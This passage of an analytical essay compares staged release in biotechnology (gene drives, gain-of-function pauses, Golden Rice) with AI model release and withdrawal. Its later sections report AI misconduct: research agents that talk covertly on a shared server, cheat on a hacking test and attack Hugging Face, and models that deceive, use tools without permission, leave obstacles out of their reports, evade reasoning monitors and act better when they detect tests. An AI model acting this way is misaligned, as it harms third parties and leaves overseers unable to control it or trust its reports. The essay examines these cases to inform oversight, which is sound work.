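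(1 + c) × (1 − s).

With c at 0.9, a drive spreads as long as s is below about 47 percent. A drive that cost its carriers 30 percent of their offspring would become about 17 times as common in ten generations, while an ordinary gene with the same cost would fall to 3 percent of its starting frequency. Scientists could use such a drive to spread infertility and shrink a mosquito population.

### From cage to island to field

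The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, last revised in 2021, sets out a path from laboratory cages to small confined trials, then to open releases in stages, with monitoring afterwards. NIH has added minimum containment requirements for gene-drive organisms to the guidelines it first issued in 1976.

Cage trials have gone well. Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported in 2018 that a gene drive aimed at a gene for female development spread through two caged populations of malaria mosquitoes and wiped out both within 7 to 11 generations. Wild populations are far larger and more varied, so they are more likely to contain mutations that stop the drive from recognising its target, and natural selection would favour mosquitoes with those mutations.

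Researchers favor testing a drive on a remote island next. But mosquitoes travel on boats and in the wind, and because a drive can spread from small numbers, a few insects might be enough to carry it to the mainland. An island trial of a self-sustaining drive may therefore itself be an irreversible release. In 2017, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped propose this kind of drive in 2014, and the geneticist Neil Gemmell argued that conservationists should not use the standard version, because it would probably spread wherever the species lives.

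Esvelt and others have designed gene drives that stop spreading on their own. In a split drive, the gene for the cutter sits elsewhere in the genome and passes to only half of the offspring. The rest of the drive spreads only in animals that also have the cutter, so it stops spreading as the cutter becomes rarer. In a daisy-chain drive, each part helps the next one spread, but nothing helps the first, so the parts disappear one after another.

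Self-limiting designs make a real pilot possible, because a country could end one by no longer releasing animals. But they need many more animals than self-sustaining drives do, released repeatedly, which would be expensive across a continent. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A self-sustaining drive keeps spreading without further releases, which appeals to health researchers and worries ecologists.

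### Burkina Faso, 2025

Target Malaria, a research project with funding from the Gates Foundation, had planned to release less risky mosquitoes before any with gene drives. It released sterile males in Burkina Faso in 2019. The next strain produced almost only male offspring but carried no gene drive. Two national agencies authorised its release in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*).

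A week later the authorities suspended the project, and on 22 August the research ministry ended it. Officials sealed the buildings that held modified mosquitoes and ordered all samples destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). The authorities also used insecticide against the released males, and the decision disrupted the plans of researchers in Uganda, according to Nakkazi's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (2025). Mark Benedict, a mosquito geneticist who had worked for the project, said that field sites would now be much harder to find (quoted in jmason.ie, 2025).

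Local campaigners had opposed the release. Moloo (2018) had argued years earlier that the project was relying on the consent of a handful of residents for a technology that might affect far more people. That objection is much stronger for a gene drive, which would cross borders, than for the strain released in 2025. Even if the spraying missed some of the released males, the genetic change should die out without a drive to maintain it. The government could therefore change its mind after the release, as a staged path is supposed to allow. The same order issued a few months after a gene-drive release would have come too late. But a path with many stages also gives opponents many chances to stop a project, and permits from every responsible agency did not protect this one from a political decision.

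### The vote at the IUCN

Two months later the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on the same question in Abu Dhabi. One proposal was for a moratorium. In a late draft of IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the sponsors asked members to consider only products that involved no modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread, which ruled out gene drives. Members accepted five amendments and then narrowly rejected the text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, reported a margin of one vote in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025).

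IUCN's members instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology, with 88 percent in favor according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025). Revive & Restore funds genetic research for conservation and lobbied for this result. IUCN (2025) describes the policy as a framework for deciding case by case, neither for nor against the technology.

Deciding case by case suits modified organisms in general, since a sterile mosquito and a self-sustaining gene drive have little in common. It works less well for gene drives, because a government that decides for itself also decides for its neighbours. In 2018, 196 countries agreed on stringent rules for gene drives under the UN biodiversity convention, but each government still decides how much caution is enough.

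### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would let the viruses spread more easily among people. Supporters say this work helps with surveillance and vaccines. Critics fear that such a virus could escape, or that someone could misuse the published results.

In 2012, after two laboratories made a bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause that lasted about a year. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

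Experts disagreed enormously about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, or between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu teams, calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Under Ord's formula for flawed safety arguments, if there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is the lowest that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, the overall risk is one in a million a year. That is about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure, but a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

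The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department began to review such projects before funding them. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics said funding officials were using too narrow a standard to choose which ones to send. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy for every federal agency that funds research. It made scientists and their institutions responsible for identifying risky work, and was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

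On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that replaced this policy before it took effect. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House had 120 days to write one and missed the deadline. In the meantime NIH identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order, including work on tuberculosis, and told researchers to suspend them.

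In 2014 and again in 2025, officials paused the work without a settled definition of what was dangerous. The Asilomar scientists avoided much of this trouble by naming specific types of experiment and stating the conditions under which each could resume. A government's funding pause also binds only those who take its money, so privately funded or foreign laboratories may continue.

### Mirror-image bacteria

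Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, with all of these molecules reversed, does not exist.

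In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might barely detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to hold it back. The scientists thought such a bacterium was at least ten years away. They asked funders not to support attempts to make one unless strong evidence of safety appeared. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously been working towards mirror cells.

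The warning about mirror bacteria might be wrong, because the bacteria might grow too slowly to matter or find too little food they could use. Making one to check would risk the harm the warning describes, but researchers can safely test some of the reasoning, for instance by seeing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

Stopping also gives up unusually little, because no company sells mirror bacteria, no patient is waiting for them, and most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which the proposal does not restrict. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where to set the limit, because some steps towards a mirror cell are also useful for making medicines. Setting it early lets people debate it before anyone has built a career or a business on work beyond it.

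### What delay cost: Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, and two decades later hardly anyone was eating it.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that this delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India, a measure that counts both early deaths and years lived with illness or blindness. They also used the option reasoning that economists apply to irreversible decisions, but in reverse. They calculated that if the government was behaving rationally by waiting, it must have seen the costs of approval as at least $199 million a year for about a decade.

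The $199 million is the smallest perceived cost that would make the delay reasonable, not a measurement of any harm from the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman attribute this cost to the political strength of the rice's opponents. But a government might also have delayed through indifference or slow administration, and the model cannot be used to tell these causes apart from fear of campaigners.

The estimate of about 140,000 life years lost each year is lower than the 204,000 that Alexander Stein and colleagues calculated in 2006 for a pessimistic case in which the rice did little good. But it assumes that the rice was ready early in the decade. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and researchers did not report one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that breeding problems delayed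 the crop more than protesters did. In Philippine trials, the version chosen for development yielded less than local rice, and Indian researchers found in 2017 that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes and stunted the plant's growth. Breeders had to switch to another version.

Supporters answer that the rules caused part of this delay. Regulators approve one insertion of the new genes at a time, and the tests are expensive, so the developers had to choose an insertion early and lost years when they chose badly. Conventional breeders can try hundreds of plants in the field and keep the best. Cheap vitamin A capsules reduced the deficiency while the rice was being developed, so the benefit of faster approval would have depended on how many children the capsules did not reach.

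The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit, citing the precautionary principle and the lack of scientific agreement on safety. The added genes have no gene drive to spread them and give the plant no obvious advantage in the wild. Some seed might mix with other rice, but a country that regretted the decision could mostly go back to its old varieties. Wesseler and Zilberman's total covers a decade. Even if breeders could have had good seed ready for only the last three years of it, an even share of the total would be about 400,000 life years, a large loss to accept for protection against a crop that farmers can stop planting.

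## Deciding whether, when and how to release an AI model

AI developers also try to contain a new technology first and widen its use later. They test a model on their own computers, decide whether to release it, and choose who gets access and in what form. The biologists took years to do this, but an AI developer often takes only a few months, and no regulator has to approve the result.

### Tests and thresholds

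Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also test its conduct, such as whether it follows its instructions and reports its work truthfully. The larger companies compare the results with thresholds they wrote down beforehand, much as American nuclear regulators did with their safety goals.

OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model anyway, with additional safeguards. Inside the company, it added stricter isolation,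 monitoring of all the model's work, and a test of conduct that a model must pass before staff may use it. The thresholds therefore work like the NIH containment levels, in that a higher level calls for stricter safeguards.

A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since February to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording may well have been poor, but a limit that a company can redraw as its models approach it gives outsiders less assurance than one that a regulator sets.

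### Anthropic's safety argument and METR's review

Much of the August report is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway, and it considers irreversible harms separately from reversible ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

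METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

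An argument that rests on a model's limits gets weaker as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the July models is little help in deciding on the next release. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, that weakens both Anthropic's evidence that the model hides no abilities and the evidence that it is well aligned, so the two are not independent.

METR's review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.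 In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

### What a test can show

A test in which a model breaks into a well-protected system proves that the model can do it. A test in which the model fails is weaker evidence, because better tools or another attempt might have succeeded. The tests of conduct have the same asymmetry, and some of it is simple arithmetic. If a developer runs n independent tasks and sees no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

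3 / n

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 54,000 clean tasks the limit is 1 in 18,000. A model that does a million tasks a day could then still fail seriously more than 50 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognises a share k of the tests and always behaves well in those. The true failure rate is then the observed rate divided by (1 − k). If a model recognises nine tests in ten and fails one test in 10,000, it will fail one time in 1,000 in real use. Developers can only guess at k. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this, the model could escape detection.

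Two competent testers can reach opposite results about the same model. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, its monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the reverse in its own simulations. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested cyberattacks significantly more often than its predecessors. Both results may be right, since the situations differed, but the institute published its finding 25 days after the release.

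Outside testers usually get little time. For Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to run five tasks. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds or whether the model was well aligned. The tests are also becoming too easy. The security blog reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR researchers, describes a similar problem.

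Safeguards also need testing after release. Anthropic admitted, as ai.rud.is noted, that the software screening requests about chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

### Use inside the company is already deployment

Testing a model requires running it, and that can also do harm. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Most of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but they could install software from a shared internal server.

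OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what went wrong. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on the shared server, and on 26 May an agent used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July heavy use by the agents brought the server down, and the managers who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using it to communicate. Their staff rebuilt the server, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

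In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its released models have, to see what the models could do. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and by 8 July they had a new message board on the rebuilt server.

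OpenAI invited in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents used previously unknown flaws, along with passwords and keys that the site's users had left exposed online, to run commands on dozens of its servers and obtain some private data.

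The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But in their written reasoning they mistakenly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the text, and METR concluded that they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

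On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Investigators connected the alarm to the break-in the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the main model involved and told Hugging Face. It could not undo everything, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some private test data into a public dataset.

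OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Systems that were supposed to be separate shared a weak point, in this case a server, as they had at Browns Ferry. An early warning also did not reach the people who needed it, as happened after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

A check tied to public release would have missed the main model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Most known incidents with rogue agents have come from companies' internal testing, and customers have caused few of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was more promising than assessing each model when it goes public. It had already tried this in February and March, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they use internally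 (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff use it, and Anthropic also has a review at that stage. This is the right time to check, but the test still requires a working sandbox. The Asilomar rule that weakened bacteria should be tested before anyone relies on them makes sense for sandboxes too.

### Holding a model back: GPT-6.1 Astra

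OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model had failed its internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and used outside tools and services without asking.

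Jain also described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at continuing when a task became difficult. Users want this persistence, but it makes a model more likely to go beyond what its user has allowed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly persistent and rarely gave up even on impossible tasks. If the trade-off is real, training for persistence may keep producing deception and overreach, so developers cannot treat them as isolated bugs.

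Outside experts mostly praised the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause of the problem.

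That warning applies to what OpenAI did next. Jain said that the company would look for the cause, train the same underlying model with rewards for the right behaviour, and use it for later versions. On 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the newsletter thezvi. The system card reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

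So OpenAI had apparently repaired the overreach, at least back to the level of the model already on sale. The retrained model's reporting was still somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra's, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons the company had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's summary of the results does not show how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of the gap the retraining closed. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground, because the model recognises more tests but its scores are similar. That would follow if the model hides bad conduct when it recognises a test, which is plausible but not proved by these results.

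Even so, the delay did little harm, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time, and OpenAI spent the seven weeks changing the model. The cancellation also applied only to release. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from a model under internal testing.

### Releasing in stages

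OpenAI first tried a staged release in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions immediately and larger ones in May, August and November, though ITPro recalls GPT-2 as the model the company thought too dangerous to release. By August two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI wrote in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Because GPT-2 was an open-weight model, OpenAI could cancel later stages but could not take back the versions it had already released.

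In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released hosted models in stages and varied who could use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described Anthropic's staged release in a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had Claude Mythos-class models in February. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June, after strengthening the safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months over its competitors by waiting.

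OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much faster. In August it paused parts of its work on the model because of what the model might do in cyberattacks, possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). After more safety tests, it released the model on 3 September to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get access "in the coming days".

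According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the general version, unlike the early version, refuses advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing a program that demonstrates an attack, and only a small group can use the model for such work. This arrangement could last for years, but it depends on the model continuing to refuse when people try to persuade it to comply.

| Model | What the developer held back | Who had access first | Time until general access | Could the developer undo a stage? |
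|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The larger versions | Anyone, to the smallest version | Nine months | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | The whole model | Partners working on cyber defence | About two months, for models of the same class | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | The strongest cyber abilities | Organisations in an access programme | Days, though the cyber limits remain | Yes |

### Does gradual release let society adapt?

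Developers often defend staged and successive releases by saying that such releases give society time to adapt. Amodei writes that because of Anthropic's restricted release, many companies secured their systems before models with strong cyber abilities became widely available. This is Anthropic's own account, and he does not say how many companies did so or how thoroughly.

The claim is plausible for security flaws, because a flaw that someone finds early can be fixed before attackers find it. But fixes take time to reach every machine. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix each month. After one week, 85 percent are still vulnerable, and after two months, about the time Mythos partners had, a quarter are. So a head start of a few days, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, is long enough to find flaws and start repairing them, but most of the vulnerable machines will still be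 exposed when the wider public gets the model. Some machines are never fixed, as the Conficker worm showed.

Schools are a less encouraging example. After GPT-2, OpenAI offered its successor GPT-3 to selected users from 2020 and to almost anyone from late 2021. A teacher could have foreseen machine-written homework by then, but hardly any school prepared for it. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. New York City's education department blocked it on school networks in January and lifted the ban in May. Schools had learned very little from three years of gradual release, but a few months of ordinary use by pupils forced them to respond. This learning by use suggests that people adapt to what they meet in daily life, and early access for specialists does not give them that experience.

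Gradual release works best when the people with early access are also the ones who have to adapt, as when a software company repairs its own products. The gap between stages also needs to be longer than the repairs take, and the early harms need to be small and easy to see. Gradual release does little to protect against a danger that appears only above some level of ability, because no sign of it would appear in the earlier stages.

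The developers' better argument for releasing models is that they might otherwise use them in secret. Anthropic's August report covers a model that the company used only internally and described as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. Outsiders cannot prepare for abilities they don't know about. But a company could tell the public what its internal models can do without releasing them, so this argument supports disclosure more than release.

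### Hosted access or open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that hosted access provides, including the ability to monitor for misuse and refuse requests. There are still strong reasons to publish.

- **Research.** Anyone can look inside an open model, and scientists can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. A hosted model may change or disappear.
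- **Privacy.** A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company.
- **Competition.** Many firms can host the same open model, which keeps prices down and lets a customer leave a bad supplier.
- **Power.** If only two or three companies control the best AI, they or a government that controls them gain a great deal of influence over everyone else.

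The last reason matters most for irreversible harm, since a small group with sole control of very capable AI might be able to make its rule permanent. Open release protects against this less than it seems to, because running a very capable model for millions of people takes enormous numbers of chips, and a few companies own most of them.

But a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, so a developer should judge an open model by what it can do without them. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it stayed below the "High" threshold of its framework. Such a test measures only what people can do with the model at the time. Users keep improving open models with better tools and further training,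 and the publisher cannot respond to that as the developer of a hosted model can.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and other models. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. Their point is fair, because a developer prevents very little by withholding a model no better than one everybody already has. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next. If ten open models in a row each raise the danger by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high, although no single release added much.

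Developers can reduce the risk before training by removing dangerous material from the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on models with about 7 billion weights. Filtering out texts related to biological weapons left the models knowing little about the subject, without harming their other abilities. Restoring the knowledge by further training on the missing material was much harder than removing ordinary safeguards through training. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and developers cannot filter out skills the way they can filter out facts. Programmers need the same skill to repair security flaws that attackers need to exploit them, so removing it would ruin the model for programming.

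A developer can also host a model first and publish its weights later, once a year or so of use has shown what people do with it and defenders have caught up. This seems a reasonable compromise for dangers like cyberattacks, but it helps less against biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take longer to prepare. Waiting also helps only until another developer publishes a similar model, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities used to break into Hugging Face.

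### What the law requires before release

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. The EU comes closer with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

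Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice have also promised to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model before putting it on the market. The Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, as well as purely internal use that is not essential to a product for others, so most of its duties probably would not have applied to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

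American federal law has no equivalent, and President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played. If a company changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Companies must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from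 their internal use of models. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

California law sets no level of risk above which a company may not release a model. In 2025 the New York legislature passed a bill that would have set a general limit, forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version without that rule, closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

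Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. For now, groups such as METR get access only when a company allows it. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, which would require a check well before release.

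## Withdrawing an AI model after release

Some faults get past every test, so a developer also needs a way to withdraw a model after release. With a hosted model, someone has to notice the fault and decide it is serious enough to act on. Besides switching the model off, the developer then has to move its users to an older version that still runs and deal with whatever the faulty model has already done.

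### Four days of flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the company's account of the mistake.

In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked good when the company tested it alone.

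The update did well on tests of maths, coding and conversation. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

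The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Training on much the same signal had caused the fault.

OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on 29 April, The Decoder (2025) reported.

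OpenAI took about three days to notice the fault and decide to act, and about one more to undo the release. That is close to the speed at which Facebook's engineers can reverse a change to a website, and for similar reasons. The model ran on OpenAI's own computers, the company had replaced the previous version only days before, and nobody had yet built anything on the new one. Withdrawing the model could not undo what people had already done on its advice, and nobody can count those cases. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

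The company promised to test for flattery and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. Announcements should make faults easier to notice, because people who don't know a model has changed may blame themselves or their question for a strange answer.

### The model that came back

Retiring GPT-4o altogether took much longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but paying customers objected so strongly that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*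 (2026) describes others who had grown attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing manner. These users wanted back a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users that could still be several hundred thousand people. They protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms that the model stayed available to software developers, who reach it through a separate interface and build it into their own products.

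The April rollback removed something people had used for only four days. The model removed in August had been in use for more than a year, and its removal took six months to become permanent. Retiring an old product differs from withdrawing a dangerous model, and users might accept a sudden removal if given a good safety reason. But they would still have to replace the model in their work, and a safety withdrawal would leave them much less than six months to do so.

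### Copies that nobody could recall

OpenAI could do all this because it never published GPT-4o's weights. Meta lost that control over its LLaMA models by accident. It announced them on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or tools for fetching them, but the copies kept circulating. Within weeks, hobbyists were running a version on laptops.

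Restricting who receives a file protects it less than one might expect, because a single recipient is enough to release it. If 1,000 approved people each have a one in 1,000 chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 63 percent. Meta then changed course, and in July 2023 it published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

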